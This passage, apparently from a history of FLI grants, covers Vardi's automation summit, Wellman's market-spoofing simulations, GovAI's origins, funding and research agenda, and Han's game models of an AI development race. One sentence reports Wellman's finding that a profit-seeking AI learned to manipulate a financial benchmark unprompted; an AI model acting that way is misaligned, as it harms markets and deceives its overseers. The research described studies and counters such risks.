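Vardi (2017) explained in slides called *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* that he had planned the summit for 2016 but moved it to spring 2017 because Washington would be busy with the presidential election. He then moved it to the autumn, citing "Democrats vs Republicans". He was also unsure what the summit should be about. He thought the speakers should discuss what to do about automation's harm to workers if most people now accepted that it harms them, and otherwise should first discuss the evidence.

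The summit took place on 12 December 2017, with the morning devoted to the challenge and the afternoon to policy, according to the agenda in the Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017). The speakers included Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher on technology and business, Vint Cerf of Google and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran the think tank New America. Another speaker, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, had worked on two reports on AI for the Obama White House, one of them about the economy. The programme included no member of Congress or serving official, though some may have been in the audience, which the association's invitation, *CRA Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017), limited to 150 people.

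Vardi had made his own case that June in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, an interview with Davey (2017). Besides the number of jobs, he worried that new ones might appear too late or in the wrong places, since driving jobs, for example, are concentrated in particular districts. He also said that computers had taken over many middle-income jobs first, so a factory worker on $25 an hour with benefits might end up in a service job at $12 without them.

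Some of the article's figures are weaker than its argument. Davey cites a 2013 study that put 47% of American workers in jobs at high risk of automation, and concludes that technology must create roughly 100 million jobs. But 47% of the US labour force of about 160 million is about 75 million, and some jobs at high risk may not be lost. The article also compares Detroit's three largest companies in 1990, worth $65 billion with 1.2 million workers, with Silicon Valley's three largest in 2016, worth $1.5 trillion with 190,000. That is about $54,000 of market value per worker against $7.9 million. The gap is still large after allowing for inflation, but market value reflects the profits investors expect, not how many jobs those companies create or destroy elsewhere.

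Afterwards the organisers put 17 videos and the speakers' slides online. The Computing Research Association's *Videos Now Available from the CRA Summit on Technology and Jobs* mentions no report or joint recommendations. Vardi had wanted to put the issue on the national agenda, but others had been working on that while his summit was twice postponed. In May 2017 an industry body held a summit near the Capitol on the future of jobs, with policymakers present, as Brown (2017) reported in *CTA's New American Jobs Summit Explores the Future of Work*. A month before Vardi's summit, MIT held a two-day conference with about 60 speakers, described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Event Recap* (2017). Vardi's summit, which had FLI among its 13 sponsors, was useful, but by then most people in Washington probably already knew that automation was a political issue.

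### How to fool a trading algorithm

Wellman studied trading algorithms, which were already in use. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that sent millions of faulty orders, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Knight bore that loss itself, but Wellman wanted to know when algorithms could destabilise a whole market, and which market rules, monitoring or regulation would prevent it. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016), Wellman also worried that trading systems would learn to manipulate markets without being told to.

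Trading firms keep their algorithms secret, so Wellman's group simulates markets instead. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) uses a simulation to study spoofing, the practice of placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. US law has prohibited spoofing since 2010. On most exchanges, everyone can see the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A spoofer places a large offer to buy just below the highest current offer to buy. Other traders mistake it for strong demand and raise their own prices. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the offer.

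The experiment went as follows:

1. Wang and Wellman simulated a market in one security. Its true value fluctuated around an average, and traders could observe it only imperfectly.
2. They gave 28 or 65 traders a choice of 11 strategies. Seven ignored the order book and set prices partly at random. Four used the record of orders to estimate which prices other traders would accept.
3. They ran the market 20,000 times for each combination of strategies they tested and recorded what each strategy earned.
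4. From these earnings they calculated approximate equilibria, combinations in which no trader could earn more by switching to another of the 11 strategies.
5. They added a spoofer and measured the damage. Then they let the traders choose their strategies again, knowing that the market contained a spoofer.

The fourth step applies game theory. Without it, the simulation might show only that spoofing works on traders who use a bad strategy that real firms would soon abandon.

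A made-up example shows how spoofing affects a trader who uses the order book. She values a share at 110. She estimates that an offer of 100 has a 40% chance of success, for an expected gain of 4, and that an offer of 104 has a 60% chance, for an expected gain of 3.6. So she offers 100. Then a spoofer fills the book with offers at 101. Because nobody accepts even those, she lowers her estimate for 100 to 30%, which reduces its expected gain to 3. She now offers 104, although nothing about the share has changed.

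In the simulation, the spoofer's order was for 200 units, while each side of the order book held an average of 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger. Prices rose in every setting where some traders used the order book. Those traders lost more than the others gained.

Spoofing added little to the manipulator's profits. Wang and Wellman tested a trader who bought below the average value and sold above it, with and without spoofing in between. In the smaller market, the average profit was 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without, an increase of 2%. In the larger market, it was 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without, an increase of 9%. Both increases were statistically significant, but the spoofer in the model reacts infinitely fast and never has to honour a fake order, whereas a real spoofer risks having to do so and being prosecuted.

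When the traders could choose again whether to use the order book, fewer did, but in most settings some still used it because its information remained valuable. This makes spoofing hard to eliminate, since the same information that makes the market more efficient also lets the spoofer manipulate it.

The group then looked for remedies. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018) proposes that the exchange hide a few of the best prices on both sides of the order book. A spoofer then can't easily tell where to place an order that is close enough to influence other traders but still safe from being accepted. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) tested this in a longer version of the spoofing study and found that the effort and risk of probing for the hidden prices outweighed the spoofer's gains. They also tested trading strategies that ignore the part of the book where fake orders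 are likely. Gu, Wang, Wellman and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable and less harmful in markets with plenty of orders, so thinly traded securities need the protection most.

FLI's share of this work is hard to establish. It presented the spoofing experiments as part of the project it funded, but the 2017 paper credits only the National Science Foundation, which FLI had said would generally not support the work it was looking for. The paper that does credit FLI is Wellman and Uday Rajan's *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017), which appeared in the special issue edited by Wooldridge's group. Wellman and Rajan argue that trading agents will act on their own initiative in more and more ways, so lawmakers will have to clarify which actions are legal and how to enforce the limits.

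Six years later, Wellman made a similar argument in his *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023). He said his group had shown that an AI with no goal except profit could learn to manipulate a financial benchmark. Much of the law against manipulation depends on intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts if nobody asked the system to manipulate anything. This is the liability problem Asaro raised, now supported by an experiment. Wellman also said he had worked on AI and finance for about a dozen years, since around 2011, so FLI was supporting an existing line of research. Few of the other 2015 projects contributed as much to policy.

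However, Wellman had also promised to study how trouble in the markets could spread through networks of debts and cause a panic, which is how a trading problem would become a crisis like that of 2008. The spoofing model can't be used to study this because it contains only one security and no banks.

### Rules for a society of machines

David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, also used economics, but to design AI systems. He expected there to be a huge number of AIs with different owners, and wanted to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which selfish participants produce a good overall result. A standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to them, because their bid decides only whether they win, not what they pay.

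According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Parkes planned to start with the problem of learning by experiment. For example, several hospitals might each have an AI that recommends treatments. All of them would benefit if one of them tried an uncertain new treatment, but each would prefer the others to take the risk, and none would want to reveal its patients' records. Parkes wanted rules that would protect privacy and make it worthwhile to contribute. He then planned to extend the approach to AIs that learn through trial and error how their actions change their surroundings.

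This technical project is closely related to Wellman's. Hiding part of an order book is also mechanism design, and Wang and colleagues call it that. The difference is that an exchange or a regulator could impose Wellman's rule on firms that don't want it, while Parkes's rules would apply inside systems whose designers had chosen them.

### Where economists found their questions

Economists who study AI do not seem to have taken their questions from these grants. Vardi's slides cite *Race Against the Machine*, a 2011 book in which McAfee and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that technology was outpacing many workers. So, at least on the future of work, economists influenced the FLI project.

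A 2019 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on worker-replacing technology and the distribution of income is a closer match for Webb's tax problem. It is on a Darden School of Business reading list, *AI and the Future of Work*. Economists had studied the conflict between redistribution and effort for decades before anyone applied it to AI, so Korinek and Stiglitz, who knew that literature, could have seen the connection without Webb's unpublished proposal.

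These questions are now much more prominent. In December 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson leads, published 21 essays on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but much faster (Project Liberty Institute, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, 2025). Wellman continued his work on finance with *Understanding the Implications of Advanced AI on Financial Markets* (2025), which suggests how market design and policy could deal with manipulation and legal loopholes.

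Funders concerned with AI safety later returned to economics. Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the 2015 round, gave Stanford $120,000 for a workshop on the economic and social effects of transformative AI, and classed the gift under risks from advanced AI. Brynjolfsson's lab was among the organisers. The gift was more than one and a half times the size of Webb's whole grant, and it went to economists already established in the subject.

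## The Governance of AI Programme, funded in 2018

When Allan Dafoe applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in early 2018, he was a political scientist at Yale who had studied why states keep the peace and why they go to war over their reputation. He already had a team studying how states would behave once AI became a source of power. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million, and FLI gave $2 million to ten of them. About one team in eighteen received a grant, compared with one in eight in 2015.

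Dafoe won $276,000. His abstract, on the grant page for the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), cites the AI Impacts survey's median 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He argues that avoiding the worst risks will take institutions that don't exist yet, and that academics have hardly begun to study how to design them. He planned four workstreams:

- the state of AI research and policy thinking in China
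- the changing relationships between governments and the firms that do AI research
- the prospects for verifying agreements on the development and use of AI
- the properties of AI systems that may guide how states approach governing them

He promised academic publications, workshops and consultations with leading people in AI development and policy.

### What came out of each workstream

A government needs to know how advanced a rival is before deciding whether to race it or negotiate with it. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, by programme researcher Jeffrey Ding, compared Beijing's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology, and linked its policies to drivers of AI development such as hardware, data and talented scientists. It also included an index of countries' AI potential, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. Dozens of news outlets cited the report, according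 to GovAI's 2018 annual report. But it came out in March 2018, four months before FLI announced its awards, so the grant can't have paid for it. Ding also ran a newsletter of weekly translations from Chinese writers on AI, which is closer to the "policy thought" in the proposal. In November 2018 he, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner warned in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a zero-sum contest between America and China.

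The programme's work on governments and firms started from the fact that companies own most of the leading AI laboratories, so a state that came to see AI as a military asset would have to deal with them. In *AI Governance*, the research agenda he published a month after the award, Dafoe (2018) asks what legal tools a state could use to close off AI research, how likely governments are to treat it as a matter of national security, and what a company could do in response. Two members of the programme, Jade Leung and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, wrote a short article in August 2018 about the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. *AI Policy Levers* (2021), by Fischer, Leung, Dafoe and others, is a fuller review of the US government's means of shaping AI research and deployment, such as export controls. It came out within the three years that FLI allowed for a project.

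Verification produced the least. Suppose two countries agree not to train any AI system above a certain size. Each has to be sure that the other isn't cheating, but a data centre that trains a forbidden system looks much like one that serves web pages. In the agenda, Dafoe conjectures that states are likelier to cooperate when six things are true:

1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement.
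2. They trust each other in other matters.
3. They agree on what compliance means.
4. They can check compliance quickly and publicly.
5. A cheater would need a long time to gain a dangerous advantage.
6. The temptation to cheat is otherwise low.

He thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. He was more hopeful about trust, because China and the West were on better terms than the parties to other arms races, though he made this judgement when their trade war had only just begun. None of the main publications that GovAI listed for 2018 deals with verification. The closest later work is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose many authors include Dafoe and Leung. It is about how AI developers can prove claims about their own systems to outsiders. That would help with a treaty, but it is an easier problem, since a company that wants customers' trust has a reason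 to let outsiders inspect its work.

The best scholarly match is on strategic properties. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both sides invest more in a conflict. An invented example from computer security shows why the answer isn't obvious. A program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any given one. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for a single flaw and 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10 for ten.

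If both sides search lazily, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time when *p* is 1%, 61% when it is 10%, and 94% when it is 50%. His chance then falls to 61% when *p* is 90% and 9% when it is 99%, because the defender has found nearly everything. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, it may therefore help attackers for some years and defenders after that. A state that sees only the first phase could wrongly expect the attackers' advantage to last.

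The paper appeared in a journal in 2019, but Dafoe's agenda, dated 27 August 2018, already cites a manuscript of it. The Future of Life Institute's rules did not allow grants to start before 1 September, so the manuscript existed before the grant could begin.

| Workstream | Work | Date | Could the grant have paid for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ding, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* | March 2018 | No |
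| China | Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding in *Foreign Affairs* | November 2018 | Yes |
| Governments and firms | Leung and Fischer on the Pentagon's AI centre | August 2018 | No |
| Governments and firms | Fischer, Leung and others, *AI Policy Levers* | 2021 | Yes |
| Verification | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | 2020 | Yes, but it covers companies' claims more than treaties |
| Strategic properties | Garfinkel and Dafoe, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* | Manuscript by August 2018, journal 2019 | Only the revisions |

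"Yes" in the table means only that the dates allow it. Dafoe also consulted policymakers, as he had promised. For instance, according to his own list of talks, he spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in October 2018.

### Whether FLI funded what became GovAI

GovAI gives 2018 as the year of its founding, so it would be easy to conclude that FLI's award that year paid for the founding. But GovAI also names two earlier groups that it succeeded, and the order of events is as follows:

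- In 2016 Dafoe founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale. Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was one of its founding members.
- In July 2017 Open Philanthropy supported the work with two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320. The date comes from Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, a record kept by the foundation that supplied Open Philanthropy's money. The gifts covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as salary and relocation costs for Dafoe, who would do part of the research at FHI. He completed the first draft of the research agenda the same month.
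- Also in 2017, the Governance of AI Program began in Oxford.
- At some point after that, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford £323,646 ($429,770) for Dafoe's research at FHI.
- In July 2018 Open Philanthropy made its £13.3 million grant to FHI as a whole.
- On 25 July 2018 FLI announced its award.
- By the end of August the team was calling itself the Centre for the Governance of AI. GovAI explained that the new name was partly a signal of its growth.

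The questions also predated the award. Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a talk to machine learning researchers, has the address governance.ai and his two affiliations, Yale and FHI, on every page. He lists among his projects all four workstreams that FLI later funded: China's AI landscape, relations between government and the AI industry, verification and agreements, and the strategic properties of technology. The slides are undated, but the latest works he cites are from 2017, one chart is a draft with a note to the authors still on it, and he uses an earlier name for one of the agenda's three parts. He almost certainly gave the talk before FLI chose the winners, and probably before he applied.

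The programme's name was not yet settled in 2017. That year Dafoe spoke about AI and international politics at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. The host said Dafoe was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at Oxford. In July 2018 Dafoe told Conn that his team had "identified a set of questions" it thought were among the most important.

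FLI funded the group that became GovAI, and GovAI thanked it. But by 2018 the group was two years old, had an earlier and larger funder, and had already chosen its research questions. FLI has a somewhat better claim to credit through its 2015 center grant, since FHI hosted Dafoe and an FHI employee had helped him set up the Yale group.

### Where the money went and how much it was

FLI sent each award to the lead researcher's institution, and it listed Dafoe under Yale in the 2018 announcement, its annual report and the grant page it published in 2023. Taken literally, this means that Yale received the money. But FLI didn't plan to pay anyone before September, and Dafoe gave only his Oxford affiliation in the August 2018 agenda, as did Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018), a notice for a seminar that October. At the end of the year, GovAI wrote that "we have received $276,000" and counted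 the money among the centre's own funds.

If Yale took the money, it could have paid programme affiliates who worked there or passed some of it to Oxford, a practice FLI discouraged but did not forbid. If the money moved with Dafoe, FLI never updated its list. His move makes the second explanation a little more likely, though the same group of people benefited either way.

FLI let grantees add up to 15% for their institution's overheads, and $276,000 is exactly $240,000 plus 15%, so the research budget may have been $240,000. Over three years, that would be $80,000 a year, enough for about one junior researcher. The centre had five full-time researchers at the end of 2018.

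GovAI did not publish a budget for the period, but its known grants give a rough idea of FLI's share. Open Philanthropy gave Yale and Oxford about $729,000. GovAI also shared a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with Baobao Zhang, who co-wrote the 2016 survey. With FLI's $276,000, the total is about $1.26 million, of which FLI gave 22% and Open Philanthropy 58%.

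That leaves out the £13.3 million grant. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records that it was for FHI's work on biosecurity and long-term strategy as well as AI, so counting all of it would be wrong. If a fifth of it was meant for AI governance, FLI's share would fall to about 6%. But FHI failed to spend much of that grant, and $80,000 that it could use may have mattered more in the programme's early years than these percentages suggest.

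### The research agenda

Dafoe's agenda is more than fifty pages long and consists mostly of questions. He defines the AI governance problem as devising the "global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. He treats AI safety as a separate field. A laboratory might know how to make a system safe and still release it too early because its investors are impatient. Dafoe wants the people in charge to have the right goals and incentives, and enough time, training and support.

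To show why this is urgent, he asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that one big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, lie detection or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. The governance problem is to work out beforehand what to tell the laboratory, its government and everyone else.

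Dafoe names four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to overthrow.
- Great powers could go to war, because AI tempts one of them to strike first or makes a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
- People could build superhuman AI whose goals don't match human values.
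- Competition could slowly erode what people care about, as everyone who wants to keep up has to give up a little more.

Of the four risks, only misaligned AI is a problem for technical safety researchers, and Dafoe thinks a race would make that risk much worse because safety work takes time. The other three could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. This is probably his best argument for making AI governance a separate field. He goes further and calls the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with all four risks. Institutions can pay for safety research and make companies wait for the results, but they can't ensure that anyone finds a solution.

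He divides the field into three clusters and compares them to parts of planning a new city. The *technical landscape* is like the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. *AI politics* is like the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, who want different things. *Ideal governance* is like the master plan for the best city they could build if they cooperated.

#### The technical landscape

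Much of the technical cluster is about whether AI will improve suddenly. In Dafoe's simple model, progress depends on several inputs and is limited to the level of the scarcest, min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*). Suppose the inputs are algorithms, computing power and data. If computing power and data are both at 1 but nobody has the right algorithm, progress is at 0. Finding the algorithm raises progress to 1 at once, because the other inputs were already available. Dafoe calls such an unused reserve an "overhang". If data had also been at 0, the same discovery would have changed nothing. The model gives a reason to expect jumps in AI, whereas Katja Grace had looked for jumps in the history of other technologies.

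The cluster also covers what policymakers need to know about AI safety. In his slides, Dafoe asks how much safety adds to the cost of development, with guesses from 10% to 1,000%, and whether researchers can do the work during development or only afterwards. An extra 10% spent during development would hardly slow a careful company, but if the work had to wait until the end, the company would be in the position Bostrom described, with rivals who can skip it.

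#### AI politics

Dafoe shares Bostrom's worry that developers in a close race will neglect safety. He calls it plausible that a race gets more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but points to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

He also warns that governments don't fully control how a race begins. US intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the Sputnik satellite went up in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite wasn't significant. Public alarm still changed US technology policy within months and led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA.

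For ending a race, he describes four kinds of international body, each stronger than the one before:

1. An agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. Dafoe considers this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
2. An agency that also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations, on the model of the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency.
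3. An agency with enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. An agency that develops the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

The last option would remove the race, but states would have to hand the most powerful technology to a body that none of them controls. The US and the Soviet Union failed to agree to do this with nuclear technology when only the US had the bomb.

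#### Ideal governance

Dafoe acknowledges that ideal governance is the least developed cluster, both in his document and among researchers generally. He sees a conflict between security and the autonomy of people and states, because security may require central control over AI or extensive surveillance of AI projects. He suggests making commitments early, since companies and countries may agree to share the wealth from advanced AI more readily now, while nobody knows who will get it, than once they have it.

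The agenda deliberately does not rank its questions, because Dafoe thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. That makes it a good introduction for newcomers but of little use to an official who has to make a decision this year. Dafoe seems to have noticed the gap, since his slides for FLI's January 2019 conference in Puerto Rico (Dafoe, 2019) added a fourth cluster, "Policy", for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions.

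### GovAI after Oxford

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. According to GovAI, the university told him he couldn't hold both posts, and the centre's status at Oxford depended on his staying. Most of its members already worked elsewhere, and a non-profit would have lower overheads and more freedom, so the team left Oxford. The centre relaunched on 28 October 2021 with Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president. GovAI's announcement lists a core team of ten, including both, and 18 affiliates.

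A commenter on the plans objected to the arrangement because DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and regulation of AI could affect Alphabet's share price. The commenter asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee would study whether the state should take control of AI companies, a question on its own agenda. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, and that neither industry, government nor academia would have a majority on its board. It also declined money from private companies. These rules can stop someone from softening a particular paper, but they are less useful when a group is reluctant to start an awkward one. Dafoe later gave up the presidency, and by July 2024 described himself as GovAI's founder and a trustee.

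GovAI did not list FLI among the funders it thanked at its relaunch. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders. In its 2025 round it awarded GovAI $756,000, most of it as a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. That award was almost three times the size of FLI's.

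GovAI's research has become more practical. In 2021 the organisation described most of its work so far as "fairly foundational", but said it had given policymakers more concrete advice in the previous year or two. It now focuses on the security threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose. It studies how companies should decide what to develop and release, how governments can regulate them, what international coordination can achieve, and how access to computing power shapes the outcome. The questions about companies and international coordination continue the 2018 workstreams on firms and on agreements. Computing power is new as a main theme, and it may help with verification because inspectors can count chips more easily than algorithms.

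It also trains people through fellowships and a visitor programme, and in June 2025 it opened an office in London. Its alumni work in government, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at think tanks such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Research by Dafoe and others on "cooperative AI", meaning AI systems that can cooperate with people and with each other, led to a $15 million foundation. Dafoe became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, where he oversees tests for dangerous capabilities. He is also partly responsible for working out what DeepMind should do when it expects a breakthrough, a question he had asked about such laboratories in 2018.

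## Game models of an AI race, funded in 2018

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, won the other governance award of 2018, worth $224,747. He proposed to use mathematics to study a race between developers, which Dafoe's agenda had treated as one problem among many. According to the abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), he would first model how developers behave in a race and then compare ways of keeping them to a safety agreement. These included rewards and punishments from rivals or institutions, separately and in combination.

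Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists two co-applicants, Luís Moniz Pereira of Universidade Nova de Lisboa and Tom Lenaerts, who works at both of Brussels' Free Universities. According to Teesside University, the project ran from 30 November 2018 to 31 July 2021. The team cited FLI's grant number in its main papers, so FLI's role is easier to trace here than at Oxford.

### The forerunner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at FHI in 2013. In their model, each team has some skill at building AI and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. For example, a team with skill 0.7 and care 0.5 scores 0.2 and loses to a team with skill 0.5 and care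 0.1, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 90%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out what perfectly rational teams would do. They found that more teams, and more enmity between teams, can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the risk also rose as the teams knew more about one another's abilities.

Han's team kept the basic conflict between care and speed but made the race last many steps and dropped the assumption of perfect rationality.

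### Learning by copying

They used evolutionary game theory, a mathematical tool for studying how collective behaviour evolves (Han, *Evolutionary game theory*, 2023). Each player in a population follows a simple rule, such as "always take precautions", and players tend to copy the rules of those who earn more. Biologists use the same mathematics for animals, with offspring in place of earnings.

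In Han's version, a player who earns *f*<sub>A</sub> copies one who earns *f*<sub>B</sub> with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>))), where β sets how much earnings matter. If β is 0.1, players copy someone with equal earnings 50% of the time, someone who earns 20 more 88%, and someone who earns 20 less 12%. Players also occasionally try a rule at random. The researchers calculate what share of the time the whole population follows each rule in the long run.

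### The race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built the model that the rest of the project uses. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2020 with the subtitle *A Social Dynamics Analysis of an Idealised AI Race*. Two developers compete for supremacy in some area of AI. A careful developer always follows the safety rules, and a reckless one never does. The model has six main quantities:

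- *W* is the number of steps to the goal.
- *B* is the prize for getting there first. Developers who arrive together share it.
- *b* is what the market pays at each step. The two developers divide it in proportion to their speed.
- *c* is what a careful developer pays at each step to follow the rules.
- *s* is the speed of a reckless developer. A careful one moves at speed 1, so a reckless one needs only *W*/*s* steps.
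- *p* is the probability that a developer who skips the rules at every step suffers a disaster and loses everything. Skipping them half of the time halves the probability.

The table gives a developer's average earnings per step.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Reckless developer | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) |

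Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. If a careful developer races a reckless one, the careful one loses and keeps only a small share of the market. The reckless one finishes in fewer steps and takes the whole prize, unless a disaster wipes out its earnings.

Han's team mostly used *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. With these values and *p* = 0.6, two careful developers earn 51 each per step. A careful developer earns 0.6 against a reckless one, who earns 61. Two reckless developers earn 30.8 each. Nearly all of these earnings come from the prize. Without the market earnings and the cost of safety, the four figures would be 50, 0, 60 and 30.

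### The two thresholds

When the prize is this large, the terms with *b* and *c* hardly matter, and dropping them makes two questions easy to answer.

**When are developers better off if everyone is careful?** This requires *B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Dividing both sides by *B*/2*W* gives 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

**When does careful behaviour spread by copying?** Here the team used a standard test called risk dominance, which compares what the two kinds of developer earn if half of their rivals are careful and half reckless. Careful developers do better if *B*/2*W* + 0 > (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*). The right-hand side is (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/2*W*, so the condition becomes 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or

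*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. Over two races, one against a careful rival and one against a reckless rival, a careful developer wins half a prize in total, while a reckless developer wins one and a half prizes, three times as much.

For *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 and 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78, matching the team's values. The next table shows one level of risk below both thresholds, one between them and one above both, counting only the prize.

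| Risk *p* | Earnings if all are careful | Earnings if all are reckless | Careful developer in a half-and-half population | Reckless developer in a half-and-half population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 25 | 11.25 |

At a risk of 0.6, in what the team calls the dilemma zone (0.33 to 0.78), all the developers would earn more if all were careful, but each sees reckless rivals doing better and copies them. A regulator who enforces the safety rules at that risk raises earnings from 30 to 50. At a risk of 0.2, in the innovation zone, the same regulator would lower earnings from 60 to 50. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, developers earn so little by being reckless that they should stop without being forced to. In simulations with 100 developers, the reckless rule prevailed at a risk of 0.6 and careful rules at 0.9.

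Careful development spreads through copying only once enough developers practise it. A lone careful developer among reckless ones always loses the race, even at a risk of 0.9, so the others have no reason to copy it. By the figures above, careful developers earn more than reckless ones only when they make up more than about 18% of the population. In the simulations, random experiments and copying errors eventually produce a group that large. A real industry has a few large companies and may not have time to wait for this to happen. Han and colleagues accept that encouragement could speed up the change in the compliance zone, but they think enforcement is needed only in the dilemma zone.

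### Copycats, crowds and long races

The team also tested a copycat rule, under which a developer starts careful and then does whatever its rival did in the previous step. Such rules do very well in many repeated games because they punish bad behaviour, but they don't help in a short race. The copycat falls half a step behind at the start and never catches up, so the reckless rival still wins the prize and both thresholds stay the same.

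More competitors make the problem worse. With *N* developers, the lower threshold remains 1 − 1/*s*, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For *s* = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. This result agrees with the earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and with Bostrom's worry that one careless developer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

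The results reverse if the goal is very far away. Over a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, much less than the market earnings. Two careful developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each, and two reckless ones earn 2(1 − *p*) if nobody catches them, so both do better by skipping the rules when the risk is below 0.5. But copycats now lose only one step to a reckless rival before matching it, and careful behaviour prevails once the risk exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage them to take risks.

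The chance of being caught also matters only in a long race. In the model, a reckless developer who is caught loses that step's market earnings, which is a serious loss if the market is the main source of income but a trivial one if a huge prize is a few steps away. So a regulator who relies on taking unsafe products off the market could control an industry that expects slow progress, but lose control once companies believe they are close to the goal.

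### Rewards and punishments

The grant was mainly about incentives, and the team next modelled careful developers that can change their rivals' speed. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), a punisher slows down a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows down the developer that does it.

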